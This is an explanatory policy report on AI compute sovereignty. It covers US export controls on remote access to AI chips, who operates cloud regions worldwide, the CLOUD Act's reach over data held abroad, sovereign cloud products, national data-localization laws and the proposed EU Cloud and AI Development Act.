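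The control also applies after delivery. If a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The control still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because it lacks the exemption that US export rules often give foreign products with a small share of American content.

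Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user, are exempt, so a Chinese shopping or social media company can rent any number of chips to run them. BIS does not consider these systems the same kind of security threat. An operator will have to know what its customer is running, because the same company might rank videos on some chips and train a language model on others.

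The threshold's effect could depend heavily on whether it applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley writes of power provided to "an entity". If an operator has ten unrelated Chinese customers that rent 100 H100s each, together they use 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each one uses only 1.58 million. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS makes clear that it need not. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments.

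### What a domestic operator has to do

A Malaysian company that owned 4,000 H100s and rented 2,400 of them to Chinese AI developers would be giving those customers access to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. It would have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence if it wanted to continue. Otherwise it would face what BIS calls "future export restrictions", which could stop it from buying more American chips.

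The company must obtain the licence by the deadline, not just apply for it, so it depends on how quickly BIS processes the application. It could instead cut its Chinese business to just under 760 chips, but it would then have to find new customers for about 1,640 chips, or 41 percent of its capacity, in three months.

Either way, the company has to learn much more about its customers. BIS expects data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau. A customer in Singapore might be a subsidiary of a Chinese group or resell its chip-hours to one. The operator needs contracts that restrict reselling, staff who can trace ownership, and some way to notice when a customer's use changes. These costs are largely fixed, so they are a bigger burden for a company with one data centre than for a hyperscaler that already runs export checks around the world.

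Operators may also face problems over past business. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 may dispute those assertions, but a small company might not want to challenge the agency that controls its chip supply.

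The host country's government also has a reason to watch its data centre operators. BIS threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a worse status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia could lose trade in unrelated goods because of what a few private data centres do.

The rule also makes it harder for a country to avoid these controls by designing its own chips. Chip factories must already presume that an advanced processor from a designer without approved status is a controlled AI chip, and BIS has reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a place that needs a licence. A Brazilian start-up that wants a factory in Taiwan to make its processor may have to prove more than before.

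### Purpose and reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its rule is meant to stop companies from using rented machines to get around the limits on buying them (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, press release, 2026). It argues that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence services with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS adds that it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, so operators who want it changed may have to persuade more than BIS.

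John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He meant the most advanced chips; case-by-case reviews can still allow some sales of weaker ones and some rentals. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, emphasizes the extra scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres, many of which have non-American operators.

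The Thai government was reviewing the measures the day before they took effect and cited a 0.7 percent "chip import share", according to a headline in The Nation, a Bangkok newspaper. If that figure is the share of Thailand's chip trade that the rule affects, the direct cost to the country may be small. The effect on data centres could still be large, because a few thousand AI chips can be a minor import for the country but most of a local cloud company's business.

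A Thai technology industry source cited in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to suffer the least disruption, and Thai and other non-American operators to face slower purchases, higher costs and possible project delays. Limits on customers could also leave some of these operators' chips idle. Unnamed analysts in the same article believe some corporate customers will move to American platforms for more certain access to the newest chips. Ordinary colocation and cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips should continue as before.

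This is a forecast, and much of it relies on one unnamed person. American clouds certainly have a legal advantage, but its commercial size is uncertain. By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short to show up in market shares or completed projects. The first useful evidence will be how long BIS takes to decide on Thai and Malaysian applications, how many it refuses, and whether suppliers begin to serve American buyers first. If BIS approves most local orders within a few weeks, the exclusion will save hyperscalers little more than paperwork. If applications take many months, local companies could miss a whole generation of chips.

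Local customers could benefit for a while, because an operator that loses its Chinese tenants has to fill the space and may offer Thai universities and start-ups a discount. The Thai source also expects Chinese cloud companies in the country to consider Chinese-designed chips. If those chips are good enough, American clouds will gain fewer customers than the forecast implies.

### Other American measures

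The Trump administration is also promoting exports. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government can give chosen packages diplomatic and financial support, but the companies must still comply with export controls. A package for Thailand could have official backing and still need a licence if a Thai company owned the chips.

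Members of Congress have proposed further controls. The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That might make BIS more willing to approve local owners, since it could check that chips had stayed in Malaysia, but it would also let the US government always see where those owners keep their machines. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access to controlled chips explicitly under export-control law. BIS could then regulate rentals themselves, including those below the present threshold.

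## Who controls a data centre on national soil?

The host government can inspect a data centre, tax it or close it. But if an American company operates the site, a US court can order that company to hand over data stored there. And if the chips are American, US export law limits what their owner can do with them, even when the owner is the host government.

### Three levels of control

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the question of control into three levels:

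1. **Territory:** how much AI compute is inside the country?
2. **Operator:** which country do the companies that own the AI data centres come from?
3. **Chip vendor:** which country do the companies that supply the AI chips come from?

The three researchers, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied these levels to nine public cloud companies that together have about 70 percent of the world market. Three were American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). They used each company's customer website to list its cloud regions and the chips available in each at the end of 2024.

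ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread over 33 countries, had AI chips. In 24 of those countries the chips were suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

The number of countries that pass falls sharply from one level to the next:

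| Level | Test | Countries that pass in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | A public cloud region with AI chips inside the country | 33 |
| Operator | A domestic company runs at least one of them | The United States, China and a handful in Europe |
| Chip vendor | A domestic company supplies the chips | The United States and China |

The last row comes from *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary that the data-graphics site Voronoi made of the census. The summary also puts the American share of the world's AI chips at over 95 percent.

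Satariano and Mozur reported in a 2025 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies ran 63 of the 106 regions outside the United States. The European Union had 27 regions, and non-European companies must have run at least 21 of them, since European companies ran only six in total.

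A data centre's operator and its chips can come from different countries. Chinese companies ran 19 AI regions outside China, and all but three used Nvidia chips. If Alibaba runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Malaysia has authority over the site, China over the operator, and the United States over the chips.

The census counts regions rather than chips, which is a large weakness. It lists 27 regions in the European Union and 26 in the United States, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. It adds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana.

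The researchers knew about this problem from an earlier version of the census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), for which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from the large cloud companies. None could or would give the number of chips in any region, because cloud companies treat those figures as highly confidential. One said that some regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them at once.

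The census also leaves out national supercomputers, private clusters and smaller local cloud companies. Many domestically owned chips are in those places, so more countries would probably pass the operator test if the census included them.

### The 775 projects

In 2024, Richardson and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They followed the links it gave, recorded 26 facts about each project and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

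| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies therefore run a modest number of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because their projects are the big ones. Their true share of investment could be as high as 84 percent, if they operate everything in the last row. Their share is about 75 percent if we count only the investment with a known operator.

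Richardson and colleagues combine the 48 percent with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Counting all of that capacity, plus 48 percent of the capacity elsewhere, puts about 76 percent of the world's compute under US jurisdiction. They call this an initial estimate, and it is rough because it uses investment to measure capacity, although the costs of land, labour and imported servers vary by country. Many of the projects were also only plans, and China reports little about its data centres, which would inflate the American share.

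The wording of the search may have had the opposite effect and led the study to undercount American operators, because a question about "sovereign" projects could easily miss an Amazon region not advertised as sovereign. The study also defines operators broadly, including colocation firms such as Equinix, which rent space to tenants. These firms usually can't read their tenants' data, so an American operator doesn't always mean that a US court can obtain the data stored there.

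The data end in the third quarter of 2024. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted more new sovereign AI infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024, and nobody has yet repeated the operator count for the newer projects.

### How two governments can give orders at one site

The host country and the operator's home country both have authority over a data centre, but in practice they have different powers. Malaysian police can enter a building in Johor, seize servers or cut off the electricity. American police can't do this, but a US court can order Amazon's staff in Seattle to log in remotely and copy a file out of Malaysia.

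American operators are the more common source of this second authority. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator was American, and in eight it was all Chinese. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. Replacing an American cloud with a Chinese one would expose a country to China's National Intelligence Law instead, which obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence work, including abroad.

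Like the United States, other countries claim data that their companies hold abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's white paper *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists Brazil, Mexico, France and many others. But few of them have companies that run data centres all over the world, so the American claim matters far more.

### A US demand for data held abroad

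In 2013 a US judge approved a warrant for emails in a drug case, and Microsoft refused to hand them over because they were on a server in Ireland. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The US Congress settled the matter while the case was before the Supreme Court. Its *CLOUD Act* (2018) requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

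Suppose a US prosecutor is investigating a fraud and wants files that a Malaysian company keeps in Amazon's Malaysian region. The demand would go roughly like this:

1. **The prosecutor decides whom to ask.** Justice Department guidance is to go to the customer first, if that is practical and won't compromise the investigation.
2. **The prosecutor applies for a warrant.** An independent judge has to find probable cause that someone committed a specific crime and that the files contain evidence of it. The warrant has to describe what it covers, and it can't authorize bulk collection.
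3. **The prosecutor serves the warrant on Amazon.** If Amazon can retrieve the files, it makes no difference that they are in Malaysia.
4. **Amazon may tell its customer.** A judge can forbid this if it might endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Under department policy such an order generally lasts no more than a year.
5. **Amazon complies or objects.** The Act gives it 14 days to file a motion to cancel or narrow the demand on the ground that it conflicts with certain foreign laws.

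Amazon can file this motion only if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". Such a government must have a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the United States, and its own law must give providers similar rights to object.

The judge can then cancel or change the demand only if they find that disclosure would break that country's law, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favour doing so. To decide the last point, the judge weighs the needs of the investigation, the foreign government's interests, the penalties Amazon would face abroad, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the data another way. Until the judge rules, Amazon has to preserve the files but normally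 doesn't have to hand them over.

Without an agreement between Malaysia and the United States, Amazon couldn't use this motion. It could still ask the court to weigh the conflict of laws under older principles, which the Act leaves in place. The Justice Department says prosecutors might narrow the request, negotiate, or ask the Malaysian authorities for help under a legal assistance treaty. If none of this worked, Amazon would have to break either US or Malaysian law.

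A government that worries about such demands could therefore try to negotiate an agreement before buying chips. An agreement would also let its own police send orders directly to American providers, which is quicker than going through a treaty. But the US Attorney General has to certify that the country protects privacy and civil liberties, and some governments wouldn't qualify. The European Union, which has far more bargaining power than Malaysia, still had no agreement in December 2025.

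Buying from a domestic cloud company reduces exposure to US law but may not end it. US courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States, which the U.S. Department of Justice says depends on the facts of each case. A Malaysian cloud company with only Malaysian customers is probably outside their jurisdiction, but one that advertises in California and serves hundreds of American firms may fall within it.

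It is hard to tell how often any of this happens to foreign companies and governments. Amazon says no request has led it to disclose to the US government any business or government content stored outside the United States. This is one company's account of itself, but it suggests that such disclosures are rare.

### What customer-held keys change

Encryption scrambles data so only someone with the key can read it. Amazon can unscramble the files before handing them over if it holds the key, but it can produce only scrambled files if the Malaysian company keeps the key on its own machines. The CLOUD Act creates no new power to make a provider decrypt data, so the prosecutor would have to get the key from the customer, who would then at least know about the demand.

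Encrypting data with a key the customer holds works well for a stored archive but less well for AI. Chips normally have to work on unencrypted data, so the customer has to release the key, or let the cloud use it, while a model is training or answering questions. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the data in a part of the chip's memory that the cloud company's staff can't read. The customer then has to trust the chip's design, which is usually American too.

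Keys also don't hide from the provider who its customer is, when the customer logged in, how many chips it used or what it paid, and the Act covers such records too. If the customer withdraws its key, the cloud can no longer read the stored files, but this doesn't undo any earlier copying.

### Testing the sovereign clouds

American companies now sell products that promise foreign governments more control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford issue brief, examine the main ones. All of those below can keep data and computing inside the customer's country or region, so they pass the territory test. They differ on the operator:

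| Product | Who operates it | What a US court could reach through the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Anything Microsoft can read; customers can keep their own keys |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | German subsidiaries that Amazon wholly owns, with staff living in the EU | Unclear; depends on how much control the American parent has |
| S3NS and Bleu, in France | French-controlled companies using Google and Microsoft technology respectively | Probably little |
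| Google Distributed Cloud, disconnected version | Cleared local staff, on the customer's premises | Very little while it stays disconnected |
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Usually a domestic telecoms company | Little, unless that company also does business in the US |

None of them passes the chip test, because Nvidia supplies most of the chips and the ones Amazon and Google design are also American.

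Microsoft's product improves on an ordinary cloud region mainly in how it handles encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight orders to suspend service in Europe, and to compensate customers if the companies disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the companies are still exposed to US law, since otherwise they would have no such orders to fight. The promises to fight a suspension apply to Europe, so a customer in Thailand or Brazil can't count on them.

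Amazon says its €7.8 billion European cloud will have "zero operational control outside of EU" borders. It is uncertain whether that would satisfy an American judge, because the Act applies to data a company controls, and a parent company can often instruct its subsidiary. The Justice Department says only that control over a subsidiary's data depends on the facts. A technical barrier that actually prevented staff in Seattle from accessing the data would help Amazon's case more than registering a company in Germany.

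The French arrangement is stronger because the operators have French owners. Thales, a French defence and technology group, holds the majority of S3NS, while the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange own Bleu. Google and Microsoft supply technology without running the services. But the operators still need that technology and will need updates to it.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper comparing AI with the struggle over national oil, points out that control triggers legal liability under many regulations, so cloud companies take on or give up control to manage that liability. A government that buys a partner-run cloud should check who has to fix security holes, because the American supplier and the local operator might each say it is the other's job.

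Buying from Nvidia comes closest to domestic ownership, but it also ties the country most tightly to one chip supplier. Nvidia sells a complete, pre-designed AI data centre that a telecoms company can in some cases have working within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found projects that Nvidia had led or supported in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. Nvidia doesn't hold the customers' data, so a warrant served on it would not produce any of that data.

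Most countries outside Europe have fewer options than the table shows, because Amazon's separate cloud exists only in Europe. Microsoft and Google have found local partners in more places. In Malaysia, for example, the local company DNeX runs disconnected systems that use Google's technology.

### Are strict rules worth the cost?

Whyman (2025), in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues against the strictest rules, which demand local ownership. France, for instance, requires clouds that hold highly sensitive government data to be at least 61 percent EU-owned and "immune" from non-EU law. Whyman accepts local data storage, customer-held keys and local staff, and says American clouds already offer nearly all of these.

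Whyman argues that such rules increase political control and trust but not technical security, because a sovereign cloud protects data with essentially the same methods as an ordinary one. They also cost a lot. A European think tank estimated that ownership rules in a draft EU certification scheme would cause annual losses of between €29 billion and €610 billion within two years. The range is wide because the losses depend heavily on how broadly the rules apply, so it is a poor guide to the likely cost.

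The report also cites failures such as Gaia-X, a European cloud project that Whyman counts as a stranded investment. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar trouble in 12 percent of the 775 projects, and in 30 percent of those in Malaysia. They broke the figures down by country, not by owner, so the figures don't show whether sovereign projects fail more often.

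Ukraine is Whyman's best example. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine dropped its data-localization rules and moved ten petabytes of government, university and company data to clouds abroad, where missile strikes on Ukraine could not destroy it. A government that fears war or earthquakes more than foreign courts takes a greater risk by keeping all its data at home.

The reply is that customers fear a lawful order to their supplier, which good network encryption and guards at the gate don't stop. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* defends the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act as a way to shield sensitive work from American and Chinese laws that apply to a provider wherever it operates. It accepts that this will mean higher costs and, for now, less capable services for Europe. The World Economic Forum's *Sovereignty 2.0* (2025) adds that Europe's earlier rules kept data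 in local buildings while access rules, encryption keys and software patches stayed under foreign control.

Whyman wants governments to solve the legal problem by negotiation. That would be cheaper than building new clouds, but the US government would have to agree and then keep its word. Whyman also supports sovereign clouds for government work where the threat justifies the price, and Tech Policy Press defends rules for sensitive work only, so the two positions are closer than they sound. They disagree mainly about whether that work needs a locally owned cloud or whether local staff, separate systems and customer-held keys are enough.

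For stored records, holding the encryption keys gives most of the protection of an ownership rule at a fraction of the cost. The case for a local owner is stronger when AI systems process secret data all day, because that data is regularly decrypted on someone else's machine. A health ministry could reasonably want a domestic operator for a model that reads patient files, but rent from Amazon for one that answers questions about clinic opening hours.

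### When the state owns everything in the building

Suppose a public body in Thailand owns the land, the building and the servers, and employs everyone who works there. This arrangement passes the first two tests. It brings a real gain in control over data, because a US prosecutor who wants the data would have no American operator to send a warrant to and would have to ask the Thai authorities.

A country that owns a data centre at home has almost certainly bought American chips for it. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had GPU information. Those chips run on Nvidia's software, and engineers write their programs to suit it. Switching to AMD or Intel chips would require extensive rewriting, and both companies are also American.

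The Thai engineers could manage scheduling, cooling and security themselves, but they would have to report to Nvidia any fault deep in the chip's software. Open-source models and tools reduce this dependence in the higher layers of software, where the engineers can read and change the code.

US export law applies to the chips no matter who owns them or where they are. Under the November 2026 rule, the Thai body needs a licence to buy advanced chips, pass them on to another Thai user or rent large numbers of them to Chinese companies. The US government can't send inspectors into a Thai public building without permission, but it can block the next shipment. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, US export controls delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

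Export controls and the CLOUD Act therefore give Washington different kinds of power. A domestic operator can put a country's data largely out of reach of American warrants, but the US can still limit how many chips the country may add. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the level that matters most depends on what a government wants. A government worried about the privacy of tax records should look first at the operator, while one that wants to double its computing power every two years should look first at the chip vendor.

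Few countries can do much about their dependence on foreign chip vendors. Japan, France and the United Arab Emirates all have companies working on chips designed or made at home, but these efforts will take years and may not succeed. African officials have discussed putting Huawei's AI chips into existing data centres, which would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries spread their dependence over several suppliers and insist on systems that can work together. A cluster with both Nvidia and Huawei chips would be harder for either the American or the Chinese government to cut off from new equipment, but its engineers would have to maintain two sets of software.

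## Do data-localization laws require domestic ownership?

Data-localization laws usually don't require domestic ownership. Most regulate where companies keep or process data, so an American cloud company can comply by using a data centre inside the country. A few rules also restrict who may control the provider. The European Union is debating one that would keep American clouds out of its most sensitive government work.

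### Five kinds of duty

Governments use the word "localization" for duties that have very different effects on AI:

- **Keep a copy at home.** The company can send the data anywhere as long as an up-to-date copy stays in the country.
- **Store only at home.** The lasting record must be in the country. Some rules let a company process the data abroad for a short time if it then deletes it there.
- **Process at home.** The computing must happen in the country too. Training and inference are both processing, so this duty decides where the AI chips have to be.
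- **Transfer abroad only on conditions.** The data can leave if, for example, the destination has a good enough privacy law.
- **Use a domestically controlled provider.** The company's owners matter as well as the location of its machines.

The table checks each duty against the five ways to rent or own compute.

| Duty | Foreign cloud region | Hyperscaler's region in the country | Domestic cloud company | Own cluster in rented space | State cluster |
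|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy at home | Yes, with a copy at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Store only at home | Only for brief processing, if the law allows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process at home | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer only on conditions | Yes, if the transfer meets them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domestically controlled provider | No | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |

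A hyperscaler has to keep its backups and technical support in the country too. If an engineer in Seattle opens a file stored in Malaysia to fix a fault, a regulator may count that as a transfer. "Usually" in the bottom row allows for laws that also take the landlord or other contractors into account.

Under the first four duties, owning chips has no legal advantage over renting chips in the same city from an American company. But renting locally requires a cloud region with AI chips, and only 33 countries had one at the end of 2024, according to the Oxford census of cloud regions. Elsewhere, a duty to process data at home can push a government towards buying its own chips, even though the law doesn't mention ownership.

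### Laws in five countries

In one of the best-known storage rules, the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies in April 2018 to keep all their payment data, including full transaction details, "stored in a system only in India". It clarified in 2019 that they could process a payment abroad if they deleted the data there and brought it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. The bank barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers in July 2021 for breaking the rule. It lifted the ban in June 2022 once it was satisfied with Mastercard's compliance, without requiring the company to have an Indian owner.

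Kenya's 2021 data protection regulations cover personal data used for purposes such as health care, elections, basic education and civil registration. An organisation must either process the data in Kenya or store "at least one serving copy" there. A Kenyan hospital can therefore use a foreign cloud region if it keeps a working copy at home and meets the separate conditions for transfers.

Indonesia's Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to manage, process and store their systems and data in the country. They can do so abroad only if a committee of officials decides that the storage technology they need isn't available in Indonesia. Private companies can generally use data centres abroad if Indonesian authorities can still supervise them, although financial companies have their own rules.

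Nigeria's technology agency issued guidelines in 2013, and revised them in 2019, to build up the local technology industry. Under the guidelines, data companies must host government data in Nigeria unless they get express approval to host it elsewhere. Despite the industrial aim, the hosting requirement concerns the location of the servers, so an American company with a data centre in Lagos could meet it.

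Saudi Arabia's personal data law, which regulators began to enforce fully in September 2024, regulates transfers abroad mainly through conditions. A transfer must not harm national security, the destination must generally protect the data well enough, and the sender must transfer only the "minimum amount" needed. The law covers personal data of all kinds, including health records. Other Saudi rules can be stricter for government data.

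### The EU's proposed ownership test

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would go further. Three non-EU hyperscalers have over 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries about foreign laws that reach European data and foreign decisions that could interrupt a service.

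Its answer is a scale of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the criteria:

| Level | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | A company established in the EU, with its infrastructure and customer data there unless the public body asks otherwise |
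| 2 | Yes, if it can prove that its owner's home country can't get the data or disrupt the service | Staff and technical support in the EU, and an independent audit |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has recognised its home country | Staff who are EU citizens |
| 4 | No | The highest grade of security certificate, and no foreign control over how the software develops |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly concern location and safeguards, and the ownership test starts at level 3. The one exception at the lower levels is that a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reports since 2021, so Chinese clouds may fail even level 1.

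A company would need more than German registration to meet level 3. Auditors would trace every owner with at least 5 percent of the capital or votes, check who can appoint directors or veto decisions, and look for influence through loans and commercial contracts. Amazon's European cloud, run by its wholly owned German subsidiaries, would not qualify unless the Commission recognised the United States.

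Recognition looks unlikely under present US law. According to the law firm William Fry, a country can be recognized only if it has an EU decision that its privacy protection is adequate, cannot make providers degrade or interrupt a service, and keeps its own market open to European clouds. The firm considers that the CLOUD Act, in practice, rules out level 3 for an American company acting alone.

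French-controlled clouds that run on Google or Microsoft technology have a better chance at level 3. They would have to audit the source code of foreign software that affects security and plan how to replace it if the supplier failed or a foreign government restricted it. Level 4 would probably exclude them, because Google and Microsoft decide how that software develops.

None of the levels restricts who makes the hardware. Even a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

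### Who would have to comply, and when

Within a year of the law's entry into force, each EU government would have to list the public activities that matter for "public order", in areas such as defence, policing and health, and assign each one to level 2, 3 or 4. Public bodies outside the list would need only level 1. If a body had to change provider, it would have at most 12 months to move.

The exceptions are wide. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. Private companies in critical sectors could choose whether to assess their own risks, though the Commission could require some of them to do so.

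The American technology lobby and European campaigners both dislike the proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act, for opposite reasons. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) expect the act to preserve the status quo, partly because its public-order threshold leaves so many public activities at the lowest level.

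The size of the effect depends on how much work governments assign to levels 3 and 4. William Fry reports that about a fifth of public-sector workloads should fall under level 2, where American companies could still compete if they largely separated their European operations. For less sensitive work, Tech Policy Press expects American and Chinese companies to remain dominant because Europe has no credible alternative at that scale. The ownership test would be a barrier for American clouds, but probably only in a small part of the market.

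As of early December 2026, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal. The Commission published it on 3 June, and Parliament and the Council of national governments must both agree to it, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in November that members of Parliament wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies.

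The two members leading Parliament's work have drafted amendments that would tighten the audits and make public bodies justify choosing closed software over open source (Cattan, 2026, *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*). The Council has also produced two sets of amendments. Most of the law would not apply until a year after it entered into force, so public bodies probably won't have to follow the buying rules before 2028.

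### A health ministry with no AI cloud region

Suppose a health ministry wants a language model that can summarize patient notes in the national language. It has a million notes and plans to adapt an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The law requires public bodies to process health records within the country, where no cloud company has AI chips.

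The ministry could remove identifying data and send the notes to a foreign cloud region. Privacy laws generally stop applying once nobody can reasonably work out who the patients are, but replacing names with numbers is rarely enough. A note about a rare disease in a small town may identify the patient without a name. Software can remove most names, dates and addresses, but staff would have to check a large sample by hand, and the model would lose some useful medical detail.

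Removing names also doesn't lift a localization duty that covers all government data, as Indonesia's does. Anonymized notes from a public hospital are no longer personal data, but they still belong to a public body. The ministry's lawyers need to check whether the law covers personal data or all government data before the ministry removes names.

The ministry could also ask for an exemption. In Nigeria that would mean getting approval to host the data abroad. In Indonesia it would have to argue that the technology was unavailable at home, which could be difficult because the regulation refers to storage technology, not the AI chips the ministry lacks. A sensible exemption would cover one project and one foreign region, set a deletion date and require the ministry to hold the encryption keys. The cloud would still have to decrypt the notes during training, so the foreign operator could face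 a legal demand for them.

The remaining option is to do the work at home, and the computing needed is smaller than the word "cluster" suggests. If each note has about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model goes through the whole set three times, it processes 1.5 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 8 billion × 1.5 billion = 7.2 × 10^19 operations

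An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second. At a realistic 40 percent of that speed, one chip would finish the run in about 50 hours, and a server with eight would take six to seven hours. Engineers would repeat the run many times to test different settings, but one server could do all of those runs in a few weeks.

Memory matters more than speed here. Adjusting every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for this model, plus working space. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the job needs at least two. Engineers can instead freeze the original model and train a small set of added parameters, which fits on one chip. For a model with 70 billion parameters, adjusting all of them would take more than a terabyte, or at least two eight-chip servers, while training only added parameters would fit on one server.

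In most countries the ministry could buy an eight-chip server without a US licence. In Vietnam or Saudi Arabia it would need one, and waiting for it might take longer than the training. The ministry could avoid this delay by renting time on a machine that a local university or telecoms company already has.

It could also split the training. Engineers could first train the model in a foreign cloud on published medical texts, which involves no patient data, then finish training it at home on the patient notes. If hospitals aren't allowed to pool their records, each could train the model on its own notes and share only the changes to the model. The European Commission includes this method, called federated learning, among the technologies it wants to develop.

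Running the finished model may take less equipment than training it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that small language models can run on ordinary computers, so some clinics might not need a data centre. But a model can memorize and repeat parts of its training text, so the ministry should protect the adapted model as carefully as the notes and, before sharing it, check that it doesn't reveal patient details.

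For this project, a small server in the country is the best choice if a few engineers there can run it. The law would allow a foreign company to own and operate that server. The ministry would buy one only because nobody rents them out locally.

### Does localization achieve its aims?

Supporters of data localization argue that a government can enforce its privacy law only where it can reach the data. A Kenyan regulator can enter a data centre in Nairobi, but needs help from Irish authorities to enter one in Dublin. The Reserve Bank of India justified its rule by citing the need for "unfettered supervisory access" to payment records.

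The Mastercard case complicates this argument. The Reserve Bank got its way by threatening Mastercard's business in India, and it could have used the same threat to demand access to records stored abroad. A small country has less leverage over a global company, so the location of the data may matter more to its regulator.

Security is a weaker argument. Data that stays at home crosses fewer borders, but the building that holds it may be less well protected. In June 2024, ransomware hit a temporary national data centre in Indonesia and disrupted more than 200 public bodies. Officials admitted that most of the data there had no backup. Indonesia's localization rule had put the data within reach of its own authorities but did not protect it from the attack. Ukraine dropped its localization rules during the Russian invasion to get its data out of danger.

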